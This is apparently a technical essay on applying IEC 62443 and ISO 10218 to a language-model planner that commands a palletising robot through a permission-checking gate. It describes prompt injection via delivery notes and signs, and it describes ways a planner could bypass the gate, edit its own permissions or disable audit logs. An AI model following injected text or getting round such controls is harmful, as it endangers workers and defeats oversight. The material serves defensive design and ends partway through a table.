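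| Condition | The recipient can execute it without explicit installation | The same |
| Examples | JavaScript, Java applets, Flash animations, Microsoft Office macros | JavaScript, serialized Java objects, shell scripts, other scripting languages |

A planner-written script that the robot controller runs on arrival meets both definitions. The draft also clearly covers single lines of code that a planner enters into the controller's interpreter, which a supplier could otherwise say are not a program. A list of function names and arguments, like the output of *SkillComposer*, is harder to classify. It looks like data if the format only lists steps, but more like code if the format includes loops and conditions.

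The installation condition is open to some dispute under either definition. If the planner has to load a file into the controller's memory and register it in the program list, the supplier could call this explicit installation, and the rules on mobile code would not apply. It then becomes important that an embedded device must, at every level from SL 1, be able to protect against the installation and execution of unauthorized software. CENELEC's draft replaces this requirement with one for protection against malicious code. A palletising program that a planner has written badly and nobody has approved is unauthorized, but few people would call it malicious. The draft therefore weakens a rule that covers installed programs, although it widens the definition of mobile code.

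Where the mobile code rules apply, a component must be able to enforce a policy on mobile code from SL 1 upward. At a minimum, the policy must control whether the code runs and which users (explicitly including software processes) may transfer it, and must make execution depend on the result of an integrity check. From SL 2, the component must also be able to make execution depend on the result of an authenticity check, which establishes where the code came from.

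In the palletising cell, such a policy could allow uploads from the engineering laptop and refuse them from the planner. At SL 1, CR 1.2 does not yet apply, so the controller may have to identify the permitted sender by something as weak as a network address.

Integrity and authenticity checks do not examine a program's instructions, so a faulty program can pass both. Suppose the planner writes a program for a new box size, sets the release height 40 cm too high, then computes a checksum, signs the file and sends it. The checksum matches because nobody altered the file in transit, and the signature is valid because the planner wrote the file. The robot controller runs the program, and the robot drops every box from too great a height.

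The same limit applies to the owner's list of trusted origins. A product may let its owner store keys, known as roots of trust, that distinguish permitted origins from others. ISA's guidance mentions user programs among the extensions that a component should validate, to ensure that they are authorized and come from origins the owner has approved. Approving an origin makes sense for a supplier that tests each program before signing it. But a planner can write and sign a new program in seconds, with no test in between unless the integrator has added one.

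An integrator could make the signature more informative by keeping the planner's key off the trusted list. The planner would send its program to a test station with a simulated arm, and an engineer would sign the program after a successful run. The robot controller would accept only the engineer's signature. The signature would then show that an engineer had released the program, but the value of that release would depend on how thoroughly the engineer had tested it. ISA's guidance describes a similar separation, in which an owner prohibits the exchange of mobile code within the control system but allows it in a controlled adjacent environment. CENELEC's guidance on mobile code no longer mentions the adjacent environment.

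### Limits on values, outputs and functions

Part 4-2 also has requirements outside use control that can restrict a planner regardless of its role. Three of them apply from SL 1: input validation (CR 3.5), deterministic output (CR 3.6) and least functionality (CR 7.7).

CR 3.5 requires a component to validate the syntax, length and content of input used to control the process, and of other external input that directly affects what the component does. The component should reject a load of "eleven" in a numeric field, or a speed without a unit if the interface specifies one. It is less clear how it should handle a well-formed number that is a poor choice.

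ISA's guidance excludes human error, such as a legitimate integer outside the expected range, because this is a security requirement. But the next paragraph lists out-of-range values for a defined field type among the things that accepted practice checks. One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish the range the field accepts from the range the process needs. Under this reading, if the speed field accepts values from 0 to 5 m/s, the controller should reject 50 m/s but need not reject 4 m/s, even though the arm in the palletising cell should never exceed 1.5 m/s.

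The reason for the exclusion also applies to a planner's errors, because an authorized planner can send an unwise value without any attack. A lawyer might still argue that the exclusion does not cover these errors, since a planner isn't human. Some errors would pass even a strict range check. If the planner states a load of 2 kg for a box that weighs 11 kg, the value is wrong but within the permitted range of 0 to 12 kg. The gate would need the scale reading to catch this error.

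CENELEC's draft drops the exclusion of human error and adds semantics, or meaning, to the checks included in accepted practice. One of its examples is a misread decimal point or comma, which could easily happen if a planner wrote "1,2" for a controller that expected "1.2". But the draft also limits the requirement to input that can affect the component's security. An incorrect load can damage a box or overload the arm without affecting the controller's security. The draft therefore seems no more likely than the current text to cover a valid but unwise value.

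Input validation also applies to the planner's inputs. Under ISA's guidance, software should screen input to an interpreter so that the interpreter does not execute content as commands. A language model can similarly treat a sentence in a delivery note, such as "set the speed to maximum", as a command. A programmer can use syntax to separate data from commands in a database query, but the two can look identical in ordinary language, so an integrator can't rely on screening alone.

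Under CR 3.6, deterministic output, a component that cannot maintain normal operation as its supplier has defined it must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state. ISA lists four options: no power, the last good value, a fixed value, or a choice among these according to the current state. The requirement does not oblige a planner to give the same command whenever it receives the same input, though its title might suggest this.

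The right predetermined state under CR 3.6 differs between parts of the robot, and the requirement leaves the choice to the supplier or owner. A vacuum gripper that loses power may drop its box, so holding the last value is probably better, but holding the last value for a motor's speed could keep the arm moving. CR 3.6 does not help when a planner sends a permitted but mistaken command, because the robot controller is then operating normally. CENELEC's draft restricts the requirement to failures that result from an attack, so CR 3.6 would no longer require a predetermined state if the planner simply crashed halfway through a pallet.

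CR 7.7 may be the most useful of the three at SL 1. It requires that a component be able to restrict unnecessary functions, ports, protocols and services, and ISA recommends disabling functions beyond a baseline configuration by default. The controller does not need to identify the planner, because it disables the function for everyone. The owner of the palletising cell could close the network port for program uploads during production and run maintenance programs only from the panel. A planner with no authentication and no role could then neither upload programs nor run maintenance programs over the network.

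The restriction is crude because the owner cannot disable place_box, which the cell needs, and closing the upload port also excludes the engineer. CR 7.7 does not define "function", so a product may offer a switch for the whole programming interface and none for individual calls. CENELEC's draft adds interfaces to the list and ties necessity to the component's intended use, which the supplier describes. The intended use of a general-purpose robot controller is likely to include uploading programs, even if a particular factory never needs it. The draft also recommends that suppliers document each function's default state, the reason for it and whether an authorized user can disable it. If the supplier shares this documentation, an integrator could use it to decide what to switch off before connecting a planner.

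### What an audit record contains

CR 2.8 requires components at SL 1 and above to be able to produce audit records. ISA lists six categories of event: access control, request errors, control system events, backup and restore, configuration changes, and events concerning the log itself. Each record must contain six fields. The table shows them with illustrative values for two calls to place_box that have the same position and speed but different loads.

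| Required field | Load stated as 11 kg | Load stated as 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:03:10 | 14:03:22 |
| Source | planner-2 | planner-2 |
| Category | Control system event | Control system event |
| Type | Program call | Program call |
| Event ID | 3107 | 3107 |
| Event result | Accepted | Accepted |

The records are identical apart from the time. If the second movement damages the arm, an investigator can establish that the planner called a program and that the gate accepted the call. The required fields need not include the program name, the load, the speed or the pallet position, nor what prompted the command, such as the shift leader's instruction, the order data or the camera image. An investigator may be unable to recover these details afterwards. A supplier can record more, and an integrator should specify the extra fields before buying the gate.

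Some permitted commands may leave no record. Neither ISA's edition nor CENELEC's draft lists executing an ordinary command as a category, so place_box must be recorded only if it counts as a control system event. The draft expands the list to eleven categories, including reading, creating, changing and deleting data. A change to the load setting would then clearly need a record, but the record's six fields stay the same and include neither the old value nor the new one.

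The wider categories could also fill the log quickly. A planner that reads the arm's position ten times a second would generate 864,000 entries a day if the controller recorded every read. ISA notes that a component with a full log may overwrite the oldest records or stop recording, and that either response may destroy evidence. A warning before the log is full becomes mandatory only at SL 3. CENELEC's guidance mentions that an adversary might generate unusually many log entries to erase older ones. A planner stuck in a loop could do the same by accident.

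The draft also introduces a requirement, from SL 1, that an authorized user be able to disable all or selected security records, because they may contain information the user prefers to exclude. The draft does not limit this privilege to people, so the owner should keep it out of the planner's role. Otherwise, the planner could disable the log and leave no record of its later commands.

### Proving who acted

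An audit record can name the planner without proving that the planner acted. ISA defines non-repudiation as the ability to prove that an event or action occurred and which entities originated it. CR 2.12 requires this from SL 1 for human users of a component with a human user interface. An enhancement extends the requirement to software processes and devices only at SL 4. At SL 3, a planner must be able to identify itself uniquely and an audit record must name its source, but the robot controller need not be able to prove that the planner sent a particular command.

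The difference matters most when companies dispute responsibility. If an arm hits a conveyor, the planner's supplier may claim that the command came from a maintenance tool, and the integrator may blame the planner. A digital signature on each command would give them better evidence than an account name that several programs could have used. The techniques ISA lists for non-repudiation include digital signatures, message receipts and timestamps. The standard does not require signatures for software below SL 4, but an integrator can add them.

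The situation is worse when the planner works in a person's session. Non-repudiation is meant to refute users who falsely deny an action. But if the planner sets the load to 2 kg in the shift leader's session, the controller records the change under the shift leader's account. The requirement for human users then produces strong evidence against the shift leader, who truthfully denies making the change.

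Even at SL 4, proof that the planner sent a command does not identify the person who asked for it. The definition refers to originating entities in the plural, which could include both the planner and the shift leader who typed the task. But CR 2.12 requires only the ability to determine whether a given user took a particular action, and in the controller's records that user is the planner. To link commands to the shift leader, the integrator would have to give each instruction an identifier and have the planner attach it to every resulting command.

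## A permission table for the planner

IEC 62443 does not specify which commands a planner may use, so the owner and the integrator have to draw up the permission table. For the palletising cell, they write down the planner's duties, list every command the robot controller accepts, grant those the duties need and refuse the rest. The example assumes a target of SL 2 for use control, the lowest level at which both parts extend their authorization requirements to software.

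### From duties to permissions

The planner in the example must stack each box from conveyor 2 on the pallet, park the arm while a forklift changes the pallet, report progress, and stop the robot if something looks wrong. Each of these four duties has a specific result, so an engineer can decide whether a given command helps achieve it.

The inventory of commands has to come from the robot controller, since the integrator's list of tools for the planner may cover only a fraction of them. A planner given only place_box may still issue other commands, either guessed or found in a manual, and the controller will execute them if nothing blocks them. The inventory has to cover every interface through which the controller accepts commands, which may include a programming interface, a file transfer service, a web page and a hand-held pendant. CENELEC's draft amendment could make this easier, because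 the documents it recommends for evaluating CR 2.1 include a list of all external interfaces, and those for CR 1.2 include the protocols on each interface, among them any legacy or insecure ones. These documents are meant for the evaluator, so an integrator would have to ask the manufacturer for them.

For each duty, the integrator then looks for the narrowest operation that fulfils it. Stacking a box could take seven commands (approach, close the gripper, set the load, lift, move, open the gripper, retreat) or a single call to place_box. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend the single call in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois where language-model agents operate instruments. In their example, an agent that needs images gets one tool for acquiring them at given locations,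 instead of separate control over motors, shutters and detectors. They do this to make the agent more predictable, but it also simplifies permissions. If place_box opens and closes the gripper itself, the planner needs no access to the gripper. Du and colleagues keep device-level commands available for diagnosis and setup, which in the palletising cell are a technician's duties.

The gate rejects every command that the table does not allow. This is safer than listing forbidden commands, because an update to the robot controller may add a command that nobody has thought to forbid. The same rule should apply to the arguments in a call. The gate rejects a call with an unlisted argument, because that argument might switch off a limit. It also rejects a call with a missing argument, because some controllers would otherwise reuse the last value. A call that omits the load could then move an 11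 kg box with the settings for a 3 kg one.

### The table

The table covers operations that change something. The planner may also read the arm's position, the mode and the list of faults at any time. The figures are illustrative.

The last column shows how IEC 62443 treats each restriction. "Required" means that a controller must be able to enforce the restriction against a software user to meet part 4-2 at SL 2. "Permitted" means that the owner may impose the restriction, but a controller with coarser permissions could still conform. "Not addressed" means that the series does not cover it, and the reason for the restriction is robot safety.

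| Operation | Decision | Parameter range | Modes | Supporting clause | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a stored program | Allow place_box only | Pallet positions 1 to 24 | Automatic | CR 2.1 RE (1) | Permitted |
| Move to a named station | Allow "home" and "pallet change" | Up to 0.5 m/s, gripper empty | Automatic | CR 2.1 RE (1) | Permitted |
| Move to free coordinates | Refuse | None | None | CR 2.1 RE (1) | Permitted |
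| Set speed | Allow only within a permitted call | 0.1 to 1.5 m/s | Automatic | CR 2.1 RE (1), CR 3.5 | Permitted |
| Set payload | Allow only within place_box | Up to 12 kg, within 0.5 kg of the scale reading | Automatic | CR 2.1 RE (1), CR 3.5 | Permitted |
| Operate the gripper directly | Refuse | None | None | CR 2.1 RE (1) | Permitted |
| Upload a program | Refuse | None | None | CR 2.4 | Required |
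| Switch between manual and automatic | Refuse | None | None | ISO 10218-1, clause 5.2.7 | Not addressed |
| Clear a protective stop | Refuse | None | None | ISO 10218, rules on reset | Not addressed |
| Change safety settings | Refuse | None | None | CR 2.1 RE (1) | Required |
| Manage accounts and permissions | Refuse | None | None | CR 1.5, CR 2.1 RE (2) | Required |
| Stop the robot | Allow | Normal stop | All | CCSC 1 | Access control must not block stopping |

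Only three refusals are required. Uploads must be refused under the rules on mobile code, or under the rule on unauthorized software if the program needs explicit installation. For accounts, ISA's CR 1.5 requires components to protect passwords and keys from unauthorized modification, and CR 2.1 RE (2) reserves changes to the permission mapping for an authorized role. For the safety settings, the planner has no duties that involve the safety controller, so it should have no privileges there, and a device must be able to refuse users without privileges to enforce authorization.

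The rows marked "permitted" include every row that determines how the boxes move, since the standard lets the manufacturer decide how fine-grained permissions are. None of the numerical limits or robot modes in the table come from IEC 62443. The series gives the owner a reason to restrict the planner, but the figures have to come from the process and the risk assessment.

Permission to run place_box is permission to run whatever program the controller holds under that name. If a technician edits place_box to move twice as fast, the planner is allowed to run the faster version, although the table has not changed. Starting at SL 1, CR 3.4 requires components to be able to perform or support integrity checks on software and configuration, which could catch such an edit. The integrator could record a cryptographic hash of place_box when approving the table and have the gate refuse the call if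 the hash no longer matches. After an intended change, somebody would have to review the row and record a new hash.

### Setting the parameter ranges

A range needs a sensible lower limit as well as an upper one. At 0.01 m/s, the arm would take minutes over each box while the conveyor filled up. For the load, a value that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the controller uses the load to calculate how hard to drive and brake the motors. A range alone cannot catch this error, so the table requires the gate to check the load against the scale reading for the same box. If the next box has already rolled onto the scale, the gate may reject a correct call or accept an incorrect one.

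The gate also has to convert a speed value to the limit's units before comparing the two. One interface may express 1.5 m/s as 1500 mm/s, and another as a percentage of the speed written in the program, so that 100 could mean 0.8 m/s in one program and 3 m/s in another.

A speed that applies to one call is easier to control than a setting that persists, but some controllers may offer only the persistent setting. If the gate changed it, ran place_box and then restored the old value, a connection failure partway through would leave the new value in place. It is better for the gate to write the setting before every call, so that no call depends on an earlier one having ended properly.

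The number of calls also needs a limit. Du and colleagues restrict agents to approved classes of commands and limit how often agents may issue them. They also recommend marking a busy instrument as unavailable and rejecting further commands to it, since parallel calls can have unpredictable consequences on real equipment. In the palletising cell, the gate would accept one place_box call at a time, with a limit of perhaps six a minute. ISA does not mention command rate among the conditions on a privilege.

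These limits have to be in software or hardware that the planner cannot change. Du and colleagues advise against relying on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the firmware or control library does not enforce them, they say the tool that carries out the command should. The safety controller also needs its own speed limit, because the gate could contain a mistake. Even correct ranges may not be enough, since 12 kg and 1.5 m/s may each be acceptable alone but unsuitable together.

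### Modes, resets and remote control

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies to the rows on modes and stops. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application or cell.

According to ANSI, the American standards institute, part 1 provides for a mode selector that people can lock in each position, such as a switch with a removable key. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. Access codes or other means of selection may replace the selector if they restrict the use of certain functions.

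A planner could hold an access code as easily as a person could, so allowing codes raises the question of whether software may select the mode. The EU's Machinery Directive, whose requirement on mode selection ISO (2025) matches to clause 5.2.7 of part 1 in a table of correspondences, suggests that it may not. The Directive accepts a substitute for the lockable selector only if it restricts functions to certain categories of operator, and it defines an operator as a person. An owner who uses codes should therefore keep them out of any file the planner can read, including manuals and shift notes.

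ANSI also distinguishes between manual, automatic and remote modes. On a robot with a separate remote mode, "automatic" in the permission table should normally read "remote". A person with a key then decides whether the planner can command the arm. The robot controller should enforce this rule itself. If only the gate checks the mode, a technician might turn the key just after the check, and the planner's command would reach a robot in manual mode with someone standing beside it.

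A protective stop is a stop that a safety function triggers, for example when someone opens the guard door. Clearing it means declaring that the danger is over. The planner may have a camera image of an empty cell, but the camera is not safety-rated, and a technician could be kneeling behind the pallet. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists the start interlock, restart interlock and reset among the subjects that changed in the 2025 edition, so an integrator should check these rows before copying them from an older cell.

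The Machinery Directive allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A safety controller might therefore release the arm once its own sensors show that the area is clear. This does not justify giving the planner the same power, because its judgment that the area is clear does not come from safety-rated equipment. The gate should also discard any planner commands that were waiting when the stop occurred. Otherwise, the arm could start moving as soon as a technician pressed reset.

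Part 2 has a clause entitled "Local control, remote control and single-point-of-control", numbered 5.3.5 in a table of contents from DIN, the German standards institute. IDEC, a manufacturer of switches and safety devices, lists it as new, along with a section on cybersecurity. Single point of control generally means that while one station controls the robot, no other station can start a movement. When a technician takes the pendant, every row that lets the planner move the arm must therefore change to "deny", and the planner must not be able to restore those permissions by requesting control. Du and colleagues apply a similar principle to their instruments, where an agent needs exclusive control authority and an operator can override it immediately.

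### From SL 1 to SL 4

The decisions in the table can stay the same at every security level. The level affects how much of the table the equipment must be able to enforce and how reliably it can tell one software user from another.

| Security level | What the equipment must be able to do in addition | Effect on the planner's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Control transfers of mobile code, protect passwords and keys, disable unnecessary functions | The owner can block uploads from the planner, but may have to disable other functions for everyone |
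| SL 2 | Authenticate software, authorize it according to duties and least privilege, verify the origin of received data | The controller checks every operation, as finely as its documented permissions allow |
| SL 3 | Identify each software process uniquely, support a supervisor override | Each copy of the planner can have its own permissions |
| SL 4 | Support dual approval, prove which software process acted, support checks of security functions during normal operation | A serious change can need two approvals, and the owner can test refusals while the cell is working |

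A higher security level does not narrow the planner's role, and the supervisor override at SL 3 could temporarily widen it. For example, a supervisor might want to let the planner use free coordinates for ten minutes to work around a jammed box. A product could offer this under CR 2.1, although SR 2.1 provides only for overriding the authorizations of human users. The owner should limit such an override to the rows on movement and make it expire automatically.

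Product documents can make the levels appear more specific than they are. RCAN's *IEC 62443 Security Level Alignment*, which covers a communication protocol for robots, assigns five roles, from guest to administrator, to SL 2 and a check on the AI model's confidence to SL 3, though IEC 62443 requires neither. RCAN presents the mapping as informative guidance and does not claim certification. It gives SR 1.1 the title "Account Management", which belongs to SR 1.3, so an integrator who copies clause numbers into a permission table should check them against the standard.

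### Enforcement in the controller or in the gate

The robot controller receives commands from every interface, including the pendant, and can check the robot's mode when it executes them, but its built-in permissions may be too coarse for the table. The gate can apply any rule that the integrator writes, including the comparison with the scale, but only to commands that pass through it.

Restricting permissions in both the gate and the robot controller is therefore sensible. The gate needs an account on the controller, and the integrator can give that account only the privilege to run programs. If an error in the gate then lets through an upload or a request to create an account, the controller still refuses it. An administrator account would be convenient during installation, but the controller would then accept such requests whenever the gate let them through by mistake.

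Whether the gate counts as a compensating countermeasure depends on which security level the owner wants it to count towards. Under CCSC 2, it counts towards the controller's own capability level only if the controller's documentation describes it. CENELEC's draft keeps this requirement but uses the term "supporting measures", which can be functions or procedures in the environment that the supplier intends for the product. A manual that requires a command filter between the controller and all external software could satisfy the requirement. The filter also has to work in practice to count towards the level that the cell actually achieves.

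Most importantly, the planner must have no path to the robot controller except through the gate. If the planner's PC can also reach the controller's web page, the planner can bypass the gate, however good its rules are. The integrator should look for a second network port, a wireless interface, a supplier's remote maintenance connection, and an engineering laptop that accepts connections from the planner. Some paths carry data instead of commands. For example, if place_box reads its speed from an order database that the planner can write to, the planner can set any speed without the gate checking it.

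The most reliable way to close these paths is to connect the controller's network port only to the gate. According to ISA's guidance on network segmentation, a single compromised network device can defeat logical separation, while physical separation avoids this but costs more. For one robot, the extra cost may be only a second network card in the gate. A locked cabinet around the controller, one of ISA's examples of a compensating countermeasure, would protect the ports within reach. The controller should also accept only the gate's certificate, in case somebody later plugs in a switch.

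The planner must not be able to change the gate either. A planner that can install software, as Liu and colleagues' agents can, could edit a permission table on its own PC. The gate should therefore run on a separate computer, where the planner's only account is for sending commands. The controller's password should be stored only on that computer.

The gate must forward only what it has checked. CR 3.1 requires components to be able to protect the integrity of transmitted information, and one of ISA's examples of manipulation is altering command parameters on the way to an actuator. Without this protection, an attacker could change an approved 1.2 m/s to 5 m/s after the check. The gate and the controller might also parse the same text differently. If a call contains the speed twice, the gate may check the first value while the controller uses the second. To prevent this, the gate can discard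 the planner's text and write a new command from the values it has checked.

Finally, the integrator has to test the refusals. ISA's examples for verifying security functions include an attempt to gain access with an unauthorized account. The equivalent test for the gate is to log in as the planner and send a forbidden command for every row of the table, as well as values just outside each range. The integrator should then try to reach the controller directly from the planner's PC. Each attempt should fail, and the integrator needs to repeat the tests after any change to the network or the controller's software.

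### Why stopping stays available

Default refusal must not apply to the stop button. According to IEC's synopsis of part 3-3, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures, but measures from office IT often can. Clause 4.2 of part 3-3 covers support for essential functions (IEC, 2013), and CCSC 1 requires components to follow the constraints in clause 4.

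Ordinary access control can break this rule. If the operator panel sends its stop command through the gate and the panel's certificate has expired, the gate correctly refuses the command because it can no longer identify the panel, and the operator cannot stop the arm from there. An account lockout after several wrong passwords could have the same effect. ISA advises against automatic lockouts on operator workstations where an emergency may require an immediate response, and CENELEC's draft states that it is "essential that local emergency actions are not prevented" by identification or authentication.

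The emergency stop in the palletising cell is therefore a button wired to the safety controller, and anyone can press it without logging in. The operator panel has its own connection to the robot controller, so the panel keeps working if the gate fails. The rule against other paths applies only to the planner, whose PC must not be able to reach the panel or its connection.

A stop command sent over the network needs more care than a stop button. If the controller obeyed a stop from any sender, someone in the office could halt production. That would make the equipment unavailable, and availability is part of the definition of an essential function. A reasonable compromise is to require an identity for a network stop but no particular role. The gate should handle stops before all other commands and exempt them from the rate limit. Otherwise, a stop might wait behind queued movements, or the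 gate might refuse it because the planner had used up its calls for that minute.

The planner may command a normal stop, which IBF Solutions describes as new in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The normal stop is meant partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, and the robot should carry it out safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load. A planner that stops the arm too often reduces the factory's output, but it does not make the arm drop boxes. The owner can set an alarm for repeated stops without taking the permission away. Where several robots share a cell, the table row should also specify which robots the planner's command stops.

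The planner's supplier might use the constraint to argue that the gate must not refuse the planner's commands, because the planner belongs to the control function, which ISA lists as essential. Whether this is right depends on the cell. IEC leaves the risk assessment to identify which services are truly essential, and gives engineering support as an example of a service that some facilities can do without for a time. If the operator can run place_box from the panel, the cell can continue without the planner, and the gate may refuse the planner's commands or disconnect it. If nobody can move a box without the planner, the factory has made it essential, and every refusal may stop production. An owner who wants to be able to block the planner should therefore keep a way to run the cell by hand.

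## What an authorization check can decide

Permission tables like the palletising planner's have a long history in computer security, and some of the field's oldest papers describe their limits. A command can fully match the table and still be wrong because of an earlier command, the person it was sent for, the combination of its values, or something that changed after the check.

### The access matrix

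Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, modelled access control as a matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, an environment with its own powers, such as a user's account or a running program. Each column belongs to an object that needs protection. The entry where they meet lists what the domain may do to the object. In part of a matrix for the palletising cell, the domains are roles:

| | place_box | Load setting | Mode | Permission mapping |
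|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Run | None | Read | None |
| Operator | Run | None | Read, change | None |
| Technician | Run, edit | Change | Read, change | None |
| Administrator | None | None | Read | Change |

The permission table is the planner's row with parameter ranges and modes added.

The matrix works only if no domain can impersonate another. In Lampson's model, the system attaches the sender's identity to each message, and the sender cannot alter it. The gate should likewise identify the planner by its certificate and ignore any name the planner writes in a command.

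A lookup in the matrix uses only the domain, the object and the operation, not the values in the command, earlier commands or the robot's state. Lampson also described a more general design, in which an object's owner supplies a procedure that decides who gets access. The procedure can keep its own data, such as the counter needed in one of his exercises, which asks for a grading program that allows each student program at most three tries. The rule-based policies that ISA mentions under CR 2.1 can include such procedures, but a product with a plain matrix also conforms.

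### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is least privilege, which IEC 62443 adopted. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it suits a planner that makes mistakes even when no attacker is involved.

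Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires an authority check on every access to every object, during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The planner can therefore have no path to the robot controller that bypasses the gate, even during maintenance.

Because of this principle, Saltzer and Schroeder are also sceptical of reusing old decisions to save time. A gate could store the result "planner may call place_box" and skip the next lookup. If the owner withdrew the permission at 10:00, the gate would keep accepting calls until something updated the stored result. CR 2.1 does not address reused decisions. A rule-based policy would not help, since the gate would not check the rule.

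The permission table's default refusal is also one of the eight principles. An engineer who forgets to list a necessary permission soon finds out because the boxes stop moving, but may never notice a missing prohibition.

### The confused deputy

A program can have a correct identity and a suitable role and still use its authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to that directory. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing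 data.

Each check returned the correct result. In Hardy's analysis, the fault was that the compiler held authority both from its own licence and from the user who had started it, and could not indicate which one it was using.

A planner can get into the same situation. Suppose a shift leader asks it to stack an order with the heavy boxes at the bottom. A haulage company with no account in the cell has printed on the delivery note that boxes for its last stop go in positions 1 to 6. The planner reads the note through a camera and follows it, putting light boxes at the bottom. The gate accepts every place_box call because each one comes with the planner's certificate, falls within its role and specifies a position between 1 and 24. A stronger certificate or a narrower role would not expose the problem, because the planner needs the authority to choose positions to carry out the shift leader's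 request.

Hardy's colleagues first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Hardy maintains that access lists cannot solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different.

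In the palletising cell, the order system could issue a one-use ticket for each box and position, and the gate could refuse any call without one. The delivery note would then have no effect on positions, but the planner would no longer choose them either. If the owner gave the planner tickets for many positions so that it could choose again, the note could influence which ticket the planner used. Hardy's remedy relies on the program to select the right capability for each purpose, and there is no assurance that a language model will do so.

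*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies the problem in mobile robots. In one example, a robot has to carry a package to Room 101, but a malicious sign gives the destination as Room 103. The robot can reach either room without a collision. In the paper's design, the operator signs a structured mission, and a gate compares every action with it. The system also labels each value with its source, such as operator, trusted sensor, camera or model. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can normally set the destination, so text from the camera cannot change it.

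The label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. Even if Room 101 has closed, the gate will refuse Room 103 until somebody signs a new mission. This follows the general principle in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) that information from an agent's surroundings may inform a decision but does not grant authority.

A rule-based policy under CR 2.1 could compare each call with a signed order. The standard does not require this comparison, and neither the base requirement nor its enhancements require a check of whom a software user is acting for.

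### Rules that need a memory

Even a perfectly written authorization gate cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the authorization gate belong to this class. Rather than stop the planner, the gate refuses the command and lets it try another, but Schneider shows that allowing this response does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

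To state the result, let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Let P(σ) mean that σ complies with the policy, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

1. The policy judges each execution separately. A system complies exactly when P(σ) holds for every execution σ it can produce.
2. Nothing that happens later repairs a violation. If P(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
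3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

Policies that meet these conditions are called "safety properties", a technical term for any rule that some bad thing must never happen, whether or not anyone could get hurt. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as the third rule below illustrates.

| Rule for the palletising cell | Can a gate enforce it? | Reason |
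|---|---|---|
| No box goes to a position that is already full | Yes | The gate can refuse the call that would break the rule |
| Every box eventually reaches the pallet | No | After any finite wait, the box could still arrive |
| The planner never leaves the arm idle for more than 30 seconds | No | The violation shows, but the gate cannot stop time |
| Text on a delivery note never influences a command | No | The answer depends on what the planner would have done with different text |

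The last rule would prevent the confused deputy. Schneider argues that whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on other possible executions, and a monitor observes only the actual one. It therefore can't enforce the rule exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that also refuses some harmless behaviour. The signed mission, for example, prevents a sign from changing the destination, but it also blocks a change that the operator would have welcomed.

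Even an enforceable rule may require the monitor to remember earlier operations. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", because the send operation alone does not show whether the program has read a file. It refuses a send only in the second state.

The planner can break a similar rule with three permitted commands:

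1. Call place_box for position 24, which completes the pallet.
2. Move the arm to the "pallet change" station, so that a forklift can take the pallet away.
3. Call place_box for position 1 before a new pallet has arrived.

Every command is in the permission table and every value is within its range, so a check without memory accepts all three, and the arm releases the last box above the bare floor. A gate with two states, "pallet present" and "pallet absent", would refuse the third command because the second would have switched it to "pallet absent". A sensor under the pallet would switch it back. The planner should not be able to send the sensor's signal, because it could then report a pallet that isn't there.

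Such a memory can be small, since the gate needs only one bit per position to record which of the 24 positions are full. Schneider likewise expects practical policies to need only modest storage, although in theory some rules need a memory that grows without limit. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access control among the policies a monitor can enforce.

A check that remembers past actions can go wrong when each permission has a limited number of uses. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which a task may delete objects A and B once each. The system searches its permissions in order, first one for deleting B and then one for deleting A. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has no permission left to delete B. The agent can also delete A twice. An owner who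 adds a position to one row of a permission table with quotas could cause the same kind of fault.

The gate must also decide how to count failed attempts. In Agenra, an attempt uses up the permission even if the operation fails or its outcome is unknown. This is usually safer for a robot. If the connection fails just after a place_box call, the box may already be on the pallet, and a second attempt could put another on top of it. But if the arm never moved, a person or a sensor has to confirm that the position is empty before the gate restores the permission.

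CR 2.1 allows a rule to refer to earlier commands, so a supplier can build a gate that takes them into account. However, a component could meet all four enhancements while checking each planner command in isolation.

### Limits that depend on two values

The permission table limits the load to 12 kg and the speed to 1.5 m/s. Suppose the risk assessment also limits the kinetic energy of a moving box to 5 J, an illustrative figure. The energy is E = ½mv², where m is the mass in kilograms and v the speed in metres per second.

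| Load | Speed | Kinetic energy | Separate ranges | Joint rule, E ≤ 5 J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 1.5 m/s | 4.5 J | Accept | Accept |
| 12 kg | 0.9 m/s | 4.86 J | Accept | Accept |
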